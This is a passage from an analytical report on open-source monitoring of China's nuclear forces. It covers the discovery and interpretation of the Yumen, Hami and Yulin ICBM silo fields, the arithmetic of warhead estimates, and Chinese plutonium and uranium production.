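Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute announced the Yulin field on 12 August. *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* relied on Sentinel-2 images taken between 16 May and 9 August. The spacing, digging pattern and domes matched those at the earlier sites. Lee had less supporting evidence than Lewis and Eveleth had at Yumen, because nobody outside government knew of a Rocket Force unit near Yulin.

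Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, reported that Lee's images of Yulin showed at least 29 sites, 13 of them with domes. By 1 September, Kristensen and Korda (2021) could see about 40 and warned that the number might grow, and it later reached 90. Lee and the Hami team had each found a field when construction had started on roughly 30 percent of it. The Hami team's count was right because the silos there followed a grid that analysts could complete. Silos at Yulin are also about 3 km apart, but they are arranged less regularly, so analysts could not do the same there and the early count was far too low.

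| Field | Construction began | Made public | Delay | Sites visible then | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | About 15 months | 120 | 120 |
| Hami | February or March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | About 5 months | 33 | 110 |
| Yulin | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | About 3 months | 29 | 90 |

The delay in finding the fields shrank largely because analysts had learned what to look for. Even the 15-month delay at Yumen left plenty of warning, since all three fields were still under construction in 2026. But what analysts look for depends on the type of shelter China uses. If builders went back to solid sheds, or placed single silos in the mountains as they did for the DF-5, the next site could take much longer to find.

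In *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, Faust (2022), a student at Johns Hopkins University, tried to make the search less dependent on shelters. He counted 319 silos in the three fields and measured the terrain there. All three were on nearly flat land covered by bare soil or scrub, and none was more than 81 km from a railway. He then searched the rest of China for similar land with at least 25 metres of soil above the bedrock, enough to dig a silo without blasting, and picked out eight areas with room for 40 to 100 silos each. Because he had only three examples, his criteria may reflect the features of those deserts as much as the preferences of Chinese planners. Faust acknowledged that his railway rule had excluded a large part of the south-west that otherwise looked suitable. Kristensen and colleagues still listed only three fields in 2026.

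### What Strategic Command knew

US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, described the Hami discovery on social media as the second in two months, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. The command wrote that the public was discovering what it had been saying all along about the growing threat. In that statement, the command claimed to have warned about China's build-up, but it did not claim to have known about Yumen and Hami.

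The public record supports the claim about warnings. From 2018, the Pentagon's annual reports mentioned that China appeared to be considering silos for the DF-41. The 2020 edition credited Kristensen with discovering the Jilantai silos and added that China might be building more silos for the DF-5. In April 2021, two months before the Yumen story, Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" was under way. None of these statements mentioned a field of 120 silos.

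The command probably knew about the fields before the public did. Two political scientists, Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, argued this on the website Good Authority because the US government has far better ways to collect intelligence than any company or think tank. They suggested that officials kept quiet to protect their sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on Beijing. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on what the government could have seen, and officials have not published a dated picture or report showing when they found each field.

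Richard was happy to let others publish. "I usually have to pay someone to do that," he told a conference on 12 August, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. He urged people who enjoyed looking at satellite pictures of China to continue. Lee's report on Yulin came out the same day. The Pentagon's annual report did not give the location and layout of the three fields until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

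Strategic Command also confirmed that the sites were silos. This is useful support because the command presumably had evidence of its own, but it also had an interest in the matter, since the Pentagon was using China's nuclear growth to argue for an expensive modernisation of US nuclear forces. The discoveries are unusually valuable because anyone can check them without relying on the command's word, by downloading the Sentinel images and looking for the domes.

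### Wind farms and decoys

After the Hami report, China's Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation. *Global Times*, a state-owned tabloid, wrote that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines.

The wind-farm explanation was plausible enough to test, because wind farms are also large, regular grids in windy deserts. The Federation of American Scientists looked at sites elsewhere in China with somewhat similar patterns. Sharper images showed turbines at these sites, much smaller than the domes and much closer together. Korda and Kristensen found no other groups of inflatable domes on this scale elsewhere in China. They saw signs that builders might put some turbines between the silos at Yumen, but this would not rule out a missile field, since some American ICBM silos also have turbines nearby.

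Analysts also tried to see inside the domes. In July 2021 Capella Space, whose satellites use radar instead of cameras, imaged a dome at Yumen. The radar picked up the frame of an airlock and signs of activity in the middle of the floor, where the shaft should be, but little else.

The builders settled the matter by late 2021, when they had removed more than 40 of the shelters, including at least 29 at Yumen. Underneath were what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with small service buildings beside them and access roads whose wide turns would suit missile transporters. At Jilantai, Korda and Kristensen had pictures of one site just before its dome went up and just after it came down, and both showed signs of a silo. This evidence mattered because the identification had become somewhat circular. Analysts had recognised Yumen by its likeness to Jilantai, and Yulin by its likeness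 to all the earlier sites, so a mistake at the start could have spread to the rest. Korda and Kristensen had warned of confirmation bias.

Decoys are harder to rule out. Lewis and Eveleth quoted a 1992 history of China's missile programme, which reported that China had once protected its few DF-5s by digging many shallow holes and disguising them as silos. A satellite cannot measure the depth of a shaft under a closed lid, so a careful fake would look like a real silo from above.

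The argument that the new silos are not decoys is therefore based on how much work China has put into them. It has supplied them with control centres, buried cables and power lines, and it apparently repaired dozens of them in 2024. China could do all this for fake silos, but each would cost nearly as much as a working one, so it would make more sense to build real silos and leave some empty.

### The shell game

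Lewis thought China might be planning to hide a smaller number of missiles among many silos. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. China studied the scheme in the 1980s. With 320 silos and far fewer missiles, it could force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, many of them on empty silos. Kristensen observed in WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021) that those warheads would have to be nuclear, because the new fields are too far inland for conventional cruise missiles fired from US ships.

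Lewis leaned strongly towards this explanation, while Eveleth was neutral. Their main evidence was that the tightly packed grid at Yumen looked much more like the American plans than like China's older ICBM sites, which were scattered through mountains.

After more fields were discovered, Kristensen and Korda doubted the shell-game theory and asked why one large field would not be enough. But extra silos make a shell game harder to beat, and the American version would have used more than fourteen times as many shelters as China has built silos. Ankit Panda, another nuclear analyst, proposed a compromise in which China starts with a shell game and fills the remaining silos as it produces more missiles.

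In a lasting shell game, the number of missiles would stay well below the number of silos, and crews would regularly move missiles between silos. In a gradual build-up, the number of missiles would rise until most silos were full. The Pentagon's statements fit a build-up better so far. Its 2024 report said that China had loaded at least some of the silos, and a year later it put the number at more than 100. A shell game would also require repeated loading and unloading, and FAS has seen no widespread loading of any kind. But a field that is one-third full could be at an early stage of either plan. Analysts cannot settle the question with commercial images unless they can tell which silos contain missiles.

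### Lids, covers and loaded silos

Reuters obtained a draft of the Pentagon's 2025 report the day before its release and made public the claim that China had likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs into its silo fields (Ali 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*). The published version identified the missiles as solid-fuel models from the DF-31 family but gave no evidence. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggested that the Pentagon might be relying mainly on human sources or intercepted communications.

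Commercial satellite images can show missiles being loaded into silos. At Jilantai in 2021, one image appeared to show crews putting a missile into a silo, and another showed a crane working over the open shaft. Analysts are more likely to catch loading the longer it lasts and the more often satellites take sharp pictures of that silo.

The failure to see widespread loading counts against the Pentagon's claim, but how strongly depends on how often analysts had sharp images of the silos. Suppose that each loading is visible for one day, that crews load 100 silos on unrelated days, and that analysts get one sharp image of each silo a month. They would have only about a 3 percent chance of missing every loading. With one image every three months, the chance rises to about 33 percent. These intervals are only illustrative, and China could make detection less likely by loading at night, under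 cover or between satellite passes.

Events in 2024 showed how easily analysts could misread activity at a silo. In January, Bloomberg reported that US intelligence had found widespread corruption in the Rocket Force, whose effects included silo lids that did not open properly for a launch. In April and May, the FAS team saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The team could not tell whether the other 90 or so had also been covered on days without a usable image.

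When covers appeared over finished silos, Kristensen and colleagues concluded that workers were probably repairing or replacing the lids, which would leave the shafts open to the desert for long periods. They ruled out missile loading because the covers were too low for a missile to stand upright beneath them. The Pentagon's 2024 report also judged that the corruption investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair silos, and the 2025 report mentioned the faulty lids. Without these intelligence reports, analysts would have had no obvious explanation for the work they saw in the images.

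The episode also showed a weakness in counting launchers. In 2021, analysts treated visible hatches as a sign that the silos were nearly complete, but some of those hatches may not have worked, and satellite images would not have shown the fault.

The images also did not show which missile the silos were for. In 2021, most analysts, including Lewis and Eveleth, expected the DF-41. A silo's width limits the size of the missile it can hold, but the first silos at Jilantai were wide enough for either the DF-41 or the smaller DF-31A. The best visual clue came from a parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China displayed a vehicle carrying a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". Korda noted that the J could stand for *jing*, the word for a well, which the Chinese military also uses for silos. The missile type affects estimates of warhead totals because a DF-41 can carry several warheads, while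 analysts usually assume a DF-31 carries one.

Several other structures remain unexplained. At Hami and Yulin, builders laid three large parallel tubes in trenches and connected them by tunnels. Korda and Kristensen suggested they were for storage or a command bunker, but said they had no evidence for either. Hami has two underground complexes, finished in 2022 and 2023. At Yumen, workers have been tunnelling into a mountain beside the apparent headquarters since early 2025, and had made two entrances by March 2026. Any of these sites could hold warheads. Even if analysts saw a missile go into a silo, they would not know whether it carried a warhead.

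In July 2026 Eli Tirk, of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, identified two new fixed launchers at Jilantai that seem able to fire several missiles each. The War Zone's *Mysterious rectangle silos emerge at sprawling Chinese missile test base* reported that Tirk could not determine what type of system they were. In 2019, one unusual structure at Jilantai was the first visible sign of what became 320 silos. The new launchers could be the start of a similar buildup, or they could remain an experiment.

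### Access to the images

Much of this work depends on a few American companies, which can cut off access to their images. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet began delaying its images of the Gulf. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone taken since 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Planet was complying with a US government request to all satellite image providers. Vantor, another provider, said it had received no such request, but it was already limiting access to parts of the region under its own rules.

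The US government did not have to order this. Since 1992, the federal licences that American satellite operators need have let the government block images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that no administration has ever formally used it. Informal pressure can be enough. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, pointed out that the government is the companies' biggest customer (Ballinger and Toombs, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, published in 2026 by The New York Times). In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. Planet restored its Middle East service in early July 2026, according to *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026).

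None of the restrictions reported in 2025 and 2026 applied to China. Analysts could still study Chinese missile bases during the blackout over Iran, and the 2026 Nuclear Notebook includes images from that March, among them a Vantor image of an ICBM base and an Airbus image of the tunnels at Yumen. A war over Taiwan could change that quickly, because Planet's stated reason for its restrictions, the safety of US and allied forces, would apply there too. Analysts could probably still find a new silo field with Europe's free Sentinel images, as Lee did at Yulin. To examine a silo lid or a missile truck, they would have to buy sharper images from Airbus or another seller outside the United States.

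## Turning counts of missiles and submarines into warheads

Satellite images show that China has built 320 new silos and six missile submarines, but not how many warheads it has made for them. Analysts work that out by multiplication. For each type of weapon they take the number of launchers, then estimate what share has a nuclear role, what share of those China has supplied with warheads, and how many warheads go on each missile. They add up the results for all types and then add any warheads that have no launcher yet. As a formula:

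W = sum of (L × n × s × m) + R

W is the stockpile, L the number of launchers of one type, n the share with a nuclear role, s the share supplied with warheads, and m the number of warheads per missile. R is the number of reserve warheads, including spares and those made for missiles not yet in service. A launcher counts as supplied if China has made a warhead for it, even if the warhead is stored far away.

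The formula assumes one missile per launcher, but analysts can instead count the missiles themselves. Kristensen and colleagues did this for some older weapons in their 2006 study. They attributed 22 warheads to the DF-4, for which the Pentagon listed 20 to 24 missiles but only 10 to 14 launchers. They now count launchers, even for the DF-26, which has nearly two missiles per launcher by the Pentagon's count.

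### The 2026 total, line by line

The launcher and warhead figures below are those of Kristensen and colleagues for 2026. The shares follow from their figures and notes.

| Weapon | Launchers | Nuclear role | Supplied | Warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26, road-mobile | 300 | One third | All | 1 | 100 |
| DF-5A, silo | 6 | All | All | 1 | 6 |
| DF-5B, silo | 12 | All | All | 5 | 60 |
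| DF-5C, silo | 5 | All | All | 1 | 5 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG, road-mobile | 104 | All | All | 1 | 104 |
| DF-31B, new silo fields | 320 | All | 47% | 1 | 150 |
| DF-41, road-mobile | 28 | All | All | 3 | 84 |
| JL-3, submarine | 72 | All | All | 1 | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | All | All | 1 | 20 |
| Assigned to launchers | 867 | | | | 601 |
| Made for incoming systems | | | | | 19 |
| Stockpile | | | | | 620 |

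The six ICBM rows add up to 409 warheads. For seven of the nine weapons, the estimators assume that every launcher has a nuclear role and a full set of warheads. The exceptions are the DF-26 and the new silos, which together make up 620 of the 867 launchers. The estimators think China has produced about half of the warheads the silos will eventually need.

A few launchers that carry several warheads each also have a large effect on the estimate. The 40 DF-5B and DF-41 launchers account for 144 warheads, almost as many as the 320 new silos do.

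### Where the factors come from

For road-mobile ICBMs, the launcher count comes mainly from the number of brigades and the size of their garages. Kristensen and colleagues identify two brigades with the DF-31A and seven with the DF-31AG. Nine brigades with 12 launchers each would have 108 launchers, close to the 104 in the table.

The DF-41 figure draws on several kinds of evidence. China showed 16 launchers at a parade in October 2019, reportedly from two brigades. In April 2021 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that at least two brigades had the missile. A third base now appears complete, and the number of garages at the bases suggests about 28 launchers. Counting garages measures how many launchers the bases can hold, so it will overcount if China builds garages before it delivers the vehicles.

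DF-26 launchers are harder to count. One brigade's two new garages at Zhangye have room for 24 launchers. Eight brigades of that size would have 192, and two more that may be under construction would bring the number to 240. The table's figure of 300, which also comes from the Pentagon, is higher, possibly because some brigades are larger or because it includes launchers for unfinished bases.

Photographs can't show what share of DF-26 launchers has a nuclear role. Some analysts believe that crews can switch any DF-26 between nuclear and conventional warheads, perhaps even after loading it on its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that every launcher has a nuclear mission, since the mission requires special hardware, software and personnel. They assume that about a third do, and assign 100 warheads to 300 launchers. A year earlier, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda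 and colleagues, 2025) assigned the same 100 warheads to 250 launchers, or 40 percent. The estimators therefore seem to be holding the number of warheads steady rather than calculating it from a known share.

Submarines are easier to count. China's six Type 094 boats have 12 missile tubes each, for a total of 72. Some observers thought the two newest boats might carry 16 missiles each when they appeared with a more prominent hump, but satellite images later confirmed 12 tubes. Kristensen and colleagues assign a warhead to every tube, including those on boats in the shipyard. On 8 March 2026, images showed four of the submarines at the Hainan base and two at the Bohai shipyard, so none was at sea that day.

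The bomber estimate has the least evidence because analysts don't know how many aircraft or nuclear missiles the one known unit has. Kristensen and colleagues list a load of two missiles per aircraft but assign only 20 missiles to the 20 aircraft. Counting a full load for each aircraft would add 20 warheads. A second base, Lu'an in Anhui province, also has H-6Ns and new tunnels, but it lacks some features of the known nuclear base, and no official has confirmed that it has a nuclear role.

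Most figures for warheads per missile come from US statements. For the DF-5B and DF-41, Kristensen and colleagues use the maximum the Pentagon has reported, although they note that China might put only one warhead on some DF-41s to give them more range. Their assumption of one warhead per JL-3, which US Air Force intelligence has credited with "multiple" warheads, partly offsets these high figures.

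### The same launchers under other assumptions

The next table keeps all 867 launchers and changes only what they carry. Its two cases are illustrations, not forecasts. Both start from the 601 assigned warheads and exclude the 19 for incoming systems.

| Assumption changed | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Low case** | | 601 |
| No warheads for the new silos | −150 | 451 |
| One warhead on each DF-5B instead of five | −48 | 403 |
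| One warhead on each DF-41 instead of three | −56 | 347 |
| **High case** | | 601 |
| All 320 new silos filled, one warhead each | +170 | 771 |
| Three warheads on each JL-3 instead of one | +144 | 915 |
| Every DF-26 launcher nuclear | +200 | 1,115 |

The high total is more than three times the low one, while the Pentagon's count of ICBM launchers is only 16 percent higher than that of Kristensen and colleagues. Two estimates can therefore be close on launchers but far apart on the size of the stockpile.

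Both ends of the range are unlikely, because several assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. The low end also conflicts with the Pentagon's total, and the high end is more warheads than Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing fissile material could support.

Assumptions about the silos and the DF-26 affect the total most. Assuming the silos are full rather than empty adds 320 warheads, and the DF-26 could account for anywhere from none to 300 if its nuclear share were completely unknown. Doubts about the DF-5B affect the total much less because China has only 12 of them.

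### Matching the Pentagon's total

Kristensen and colleagues assign 451 warheads to launchers outside the three silo fields, while the Pentagon puts the stockpile in the low 600s. The researchers can match that figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they assign 150 in the table. Nearly a quarter of the 620 warheads therefore depend on the Pentagon's reporting, because no outsider has seen evidence of that many missiles in the silos.

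Kristensen and colleagues were more explicit about this in 2025. Their table that year assigned 468 warheads to launchers, including only 30 to the new silos, and listed another 132 for incoming systems, a figure chosen to bring the total to 600. In a note, they explained that they could not match the Pentagon's figure and assumed the difference was new warheads for silo missiles.

In 2026 they moved most of these warheads into the silo row. As a result, the number assigned to ICBMs rose 48 percent, from 276 to 409, while the whole stockpile grew by only 20. The silos accounted for 120 of the 133 additional ICBM warheads. The increase was mostly a change in bookkeeping, which a comparison of the ICBM rows alone would miss. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's estimate of China's ICBM inventory had stayed at 400 missiles over the previous year.

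The move also shrank the reserve term, R, which had been a substantial part of earlier estimates. In *Chinese nuclear forces*, a 2016 SIPRI chapter, Kile and Kristensen assigned about 190 of 260 warheads to operational forces and the rest to systems under development, future additions to existing forces, and reserves.

| Year | Stockpile | Assigned to forces in service | Remainder | Remainder as share of stockpile |
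|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 200 | 145 | 55 | 28% |
| 2016 | 260 | 190 | 70 | 27% |
| 2025 | 600 | 468 | 132 | 22% |
| 2026 | 620 | 601 | 19 | 3% |

China is unlikely to have used up its reserves in a single year. The estimators have changed where they count warheads whose location they don't know.

Silo warheads are only one way to reach the Pentagon's total. In 2025, Kristensen and colleagues named two others. Their count of 468 assigned warheads would rise to 618 if all 250 DF-26 launchers then counted had a nuclear warhead, or to 612 if each JL-3 carried three. Either change would close the gap without any reserve, though the team thought the first excessive for a dual-capable weapon. The total alone is not enough to tell which of the three explanations is right, and they describe very different forces. The extra DF-26 warheads would be for regional targets, the extra JL-3 warheads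 would be at sea, and the silo warheads would be for missiles that can reach the United States.

The Pentagon counts 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles, which narrows the possibilities a little. Korda found it unclear whether the Pentagon's launcher totals include unfinished ones. If they do, that could explain part of the 75-launcher gap between the Pentagon's count and the Nuclear Notebook's. The Notebook leaves out about 25 of the DF-5 silos that China is building or planning and about 15 training silos at Jilantai, which together would account for about 40 of the 75.

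The missile count also limits how full the silo fields can be. In the 2026 table, 155 ICBM launchers are outside the fields. If each has one missile, no more than 245 of the 400 missiles are left for the 320 new silos, and fewer if China keeps spares. This is consistent with the Pentagon's report of more than 100 loaded silos and the 150 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to them, but not with the high case, which assumes all 320 are full.

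### One warhead or several

The high case above assumes one warhead on each missile in the DF-31 family. The 2026 estimate includes 254 of these missiles, 104 on vehicles and 150 for silos. A second warhead on each would add 254 warheads to the total, a larger effect than any other change in the table.

US officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the DF-31A can carry more than one warhead. In 2020 the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center listed one warhead for the DF-31A and an unknown number for the DF-31AG, although both are thought to carry the same missile. The Pentagon's 2022 report called the DF-41 China's first road-mobile and silo-based ICBM able to carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which implied that the DF-31A could not. In March 2023, General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, suggested to Congress that the DF-31A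 could carry them. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he had newer intelligence, had made a mistake, or was reflecting a disagreement between agencies.

They kept the count at one warhead per DF-31 for two technical reasons. Several would fit only if China had a smaller design than the one the missile is now thought to carry, and the extra weight would shorten the missile's range. Zhang's research suggests that China may have a smaller design, which would weaken the first objection, but the loss of range would remain a problem.

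The number of warheads on each JL-3 is also uncertain. US intelligence has described the missile as able to carry multiple warheads but has not explicitly stated that it does. With a range of about 10,000 km, it can reach only the north-western part of the continental United States from China's northern waters, and none of it from the South China Sea. If extra warheads shortened that range, China would have a reason to put fewer on each missile.

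A smaller missile force can have more warheads. US intelligence once forecast that China would have 75 to 100 warheads aimed primarily at the United States by 2015. Kristensen and colleagues reconstructed this range in 2006. The low end was 75 missiles with one warhead each. The high end was 60 missiles, of which 20 DF-5As would carry three warheads each and the other 40 would carry one. The smaller force would have had a third more warheads but a total explosive power of about 25 megatons instead of 94, because warheads have to be smaller to share a missile.

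### Submarine patrols and central storage

Whether Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol affects the number of deployed warheads but not the stockpile. Only about 34 warheads are thought to be deployed, and one armed submarine with single-warhead missiles would account for 12 of them.

The Pentagon reported in 2022 that China had begun "near-continuous" deterrence patrols the year before. Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently, which matches the satellite images. The word "deterrence" might imply that the boats carry nuclear weapons, and some US officials say privately that they do, but no government has confirmed it. Putting warheads on patrolling submarines would be a major change for the Central Military Commission, which has historically been reluctant to give the armed services custody of warheads. Recent purges of senior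 officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, may have made it more reluctant.

A more basic problem is that China keeps most of its warheads in central storage, where satellites cannot count them. Analysts do not know how many are at any base or brigade, so they cannot check their multiplication against the actual warheads. If China kept one warhead beside every launcher, a well-placed source or a series of inspections could test the estimate one base at a time.

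Research cited by Kristensen and colleagues suggests that brigade personnel would fit the warheads on site at the three new silo fields, while other brigades would rely on their parent base. A warhead store near each field would make sense, probably underground and climate-controlled to protect the weapons from heat, dust and floods. Analysts have found no underground complex at Yulin like those at Yumen and Hami. Even if they could confirm that a tunnel held warheads, its size would show only roughly how many might fit inside.

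Storage also means that a warhead need not be assigned to a particular launcher. China could make more warheads than it has launchers, or build launchers well before the warheads to arm them. The formula estimates how many warheads China would need to arm its forces in a certain way, which may differ from how many it has made.

### The halving of 2006

Public estimates of China's arsenal fell by half in 2006, from the usual figure of about 400 warheads, although nobody thought China had dismantled 200 weapons. SIPRI had listed 402 deployed warheads for January 2004, of which 282 were strategic and 120 were non-strategic, or tactical, intended for use on or near a battlefield. Estimates from the period divided the strategic warheads into 152 for missiles and 130 for bombers.

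Early in 2006, the Federation of American Scientists announced that China's stockpile appeared to be half as big as previously thought, with some 200 warheads, up to 130 of them deployed. In November, its *New Report* put the deployed number at roughly 140, made up of about 100 missile warheads and 40 aircraft bombs. The full study counted 105 missile warheads. "Deployed" was a looser term then and included weapons assigned to forces in service even if China stored them separately.

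| Category | January 2004 | November 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | 152 | 105 | −47 |
| Aircraft bombs | 130 | 40 | −90 |
| Tactical weapons | 120 | 0 | −120 |
| Deployed total | 402 | 145 | −257 |
| Others in the stockpile | Not listed | About 55 | |
| Total given for the arsenal | 402 | About 200 | |

Bombs and tactical weapons made up 210 of the 257 warheads that analysts removed from the estimate. Comparing 400 with 200 understates the revision, because the older figure covered deployed warheads and the newer one covers the whole stockpile. The estimate of deployed warheads fell by nearly two-thirds. *World nuclear forces, 2006* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen, 2006) put that number at about 130 and called the existence of operational tactical warheads "uncertain".

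Kristensen and colleagues collected the reasons for suspecting that China had tactical weapons. In January 1972 a Chinese fighter-bomber dropped an eight-kiloton bomb in a test. In 1976 the CIA judged that China could produce more fissile material than its strategic weapons seemed to need, and that small bombs, nuclear depth charges or demolition munitions would not be surprising by the early 1980s. In June 1982 Chinese troops simulated tactical nuclear strikes in an exercise. This evidence showed that China could make such weapons and had thought about using them, but nobody had found a stockpile. In November 1984, seven months after counting 50 demolition munitions in its secret brief, the DIA reported no evidence of a stockpile.

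Arms Control Wonk (2004) pointed out that private estimates were higher than official ones because they included submarine missiles, aircraft bombs and tactical weapons. It also noted that in the 1980s the DIA had thought the aircraft too old to have a nuclear mission.

Confusing labels may have helped keep tactical weapons in the debate. A 1999 DIA report listed roughly 100 nuclear short-range missiles for China but no medium-range ones, which China certainly had. Kristensen and colleagues suspected that the agency had used "short-range" for every missile that was neither an ICBM nor launched from a submarine. If so, readers could have mistaken known regional missiles for battlefield weapons.

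The new estimate rested largely on US statements, some of them a decade old. In 1996 and 1997 the Pentagon reported that China had more than 100 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles, with others in storage. China could still have had a large number of bombs and tactical weapons as well. In February 2006, however, the DIA's director told Congress that China had "more than 100 nuclear warheads", without limiting the figure to missiles. This wording suggests that the total was well below 400.

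The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US research organisation, disputed the lower number. It said China had nuclear artillery and anti-ship weapons, and noted that estimates ranged from over 100 to over 2,000. It also objected that China had never claimed to have 200 weapons, and that Western journalists had got the figure by combining Chinese and British statements. *China's Nuclear Stockpile and Deployments* (2008), a blog post, still repeated the old estimate of about 400 by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had co-published the study halving it.

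Later estimates support the reduction. SIPRI estimated 260 warheads in 2016, and the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s in 2020. For China to have had 400 warheads in 2004, it would have had to scrap many of them unnoticed. But these later figures come from the same analysts and the same government, so they are weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be.

Estimates of China's nuclear bombs kept falling. The DIA estimated 165 in 1984, public estimates were 130 around 2004, and the 2006 study gave 40. Kristensen and colleagues now think China has none, partly because the H-6N no longer has a bomb bay. Analysts don't know how many of these bombs China retired and how many never existed. The older estimates went wrong mainly on n, the share of nuclear-capable weapons that actually have a nuclear role, which analysts still have to guess for the DF-26.

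### The 2021 range for the silo fields

When analysts found the silo fields in 2021, they used the same multiplication to estimate how many warheads the silos could hold. According to CounterVortex's *China*, a condensed version of the FAS article on Hami, China had about 185 ICBM warheads at the time, and Yumen and Hami would have about 230 silos. One warhead in each silo would bring the total to 415, and three in each would bring it to 875. The Yulin field, found a few weeks later, would have raised the range to between 505 and 1,145.

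This was an estimate of capacity with no date attached, and FAS stressed that China might leave some silos empty. By 2026 the estimate for ICBM warheads had reached 409, almost exactly the lower figure, because two differences from the earlier calculation nearly cancelled out. Kristensen and colleagues assigned 150 warheads to the new silos, 80 fewer than in the calculation, even though there were now three fields instead of two. Warheads for other ICBMs had risen from 185 to 259, partly because China had increased its road-mobile launchers from about 100 to 132.

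The higher figure now looks much less likely because it was based on the silos holding DF-41s with three warheads each, and later evidence suggested they would hold the DF-31B instead. If China fills every silo in the three fields with a single-warhead missile, Kristensen and colleagues now expect it to have about 600 ICBM warheads, far fewer than the 1,145 it would have with three per silo.

The estimate for the whole stockpile also rose after 2021. It was about 350 warheads when analysts found the Hami silo field, according to The War Zone. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Reynolds) raised it to 410, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) raised it to about 500. It reached 600 in 2025 and 620 in 2026. Of the 270 warheads added since 2021, 224 are in the ICBM rows, including 150 for the new silos.

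## What plutonium and uranium stocks allow

Analysts who count launchers still have to guess how many warheads China has made for them. Fissile material provides a separate check, because China cannot have more warheads than its plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) allow. A modern thermonuclear warhead normally uses both materials. Its primary, a small plutonium bomb, sets off a second stage called the secondary, which often contains HEU.

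Most analysts think China stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons by about 1990, so they can estimate the stocks from past production. They identify the plants, work out how much each could make and how long it ran, and subtract what China lost or used for other purposes. Dividing the rest by the amount in one warhead gives an upper limit on the number of warheads.

### Plutonium from two reactors

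China made its weapons plutonium in two reactors, one at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert and the other at Guangyuan in Sichuan. The more heat such a reactor produces, the more plutonium forms in its fuel:

plutonium in grams = heat output in megawatts × days of operation × 0.9

The factor of 0.9 comes from a similar Soviet reactor. By this formula, a 600-megawatt reactor that runs for 80 percent of the year makes about 158 kg of plutonium.

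Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, a report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, used 600 megawatts for both reactors. Earlier studies had assumed about 250. Zhang relied on Chinese technical publications, an official history of the nuclear industry, and memoirs and blogs by former workers. By the late 1970s both reactors had passed their design output, and the Chinese accounts describe Jiuquan as a "1.2 reactor", Guangyuan as a "1.3 reactor" and the pair as "2.5 reactors". This addition makes sense only if both had the same design power.

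Satellite images were less helpful because they are consistent with both 600 megawatts and the old figure of 250. Jiuquan has six cooling towers, each about 30 metres wide at the top. Zhang calculated that a tower of that size could remove between 14 and 140 megawatts of heat, so the six could have served a reactor of up to 840 megawatts.

The reactors' histories then give the days of operation. Jiuquan started up in 1966, had frequent accidents, including a partial meltdown in 1969, and did not reach full power until 1975. Guangyuan started up in December 1973 and reached full power in ten months, because its operators had learned from Jiuquan. Zhang found no production figures for the 1980s, when China was shifting its nuclear industry to civilian work, so he assumed both reactors ran at half their 1979 rate until Guangyuan stopped in 1984 and Jiuquan in 1986.

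| Step in Zhang's estimate | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Made at Jiuquan | 2.0 |
| Made at Guangyuan | 1.4 |
| Output given up to make tritium | −0.1 to −0.2 |
| Lost in processing (5%) | −0.16 |
| Used in 38 nuclear tests (5 kg each) | −0.2 |
| Left for weapons | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

The assumption about the 1980s causes most of the uncertainty. If China cut production by a quarter or by three-quarters instead of half, the total would rise or fall by 0.56 tonnes.

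### Uranium from two enrichment plants

China enriched uranium for weapons at Lanzhou, the plant whose size misled US analysts before the first test, and later at Heping in Sichuan. Producing a tonne of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 190,000 separative work units (SWU), the unit engineers use to measure the work of enrichment.

Zhang found no published capacity for the Lanzhou plant in its early years, so he estimated it from later figures. A centrifuge plant that opened on the same site in 2001 had a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, reportedly twice that of the old plant, which puts the old plant at about 250,000. By then the old plant had grown to 2.5 times its original capacity, so it must have started at about 100,000. Any rounding in those reports affects his estimate. Zhang suspected, for example, that a reporter who wrote that the plant's output had doubled by 1978 had rounded up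 from a factor of 1.5 or 1.7.

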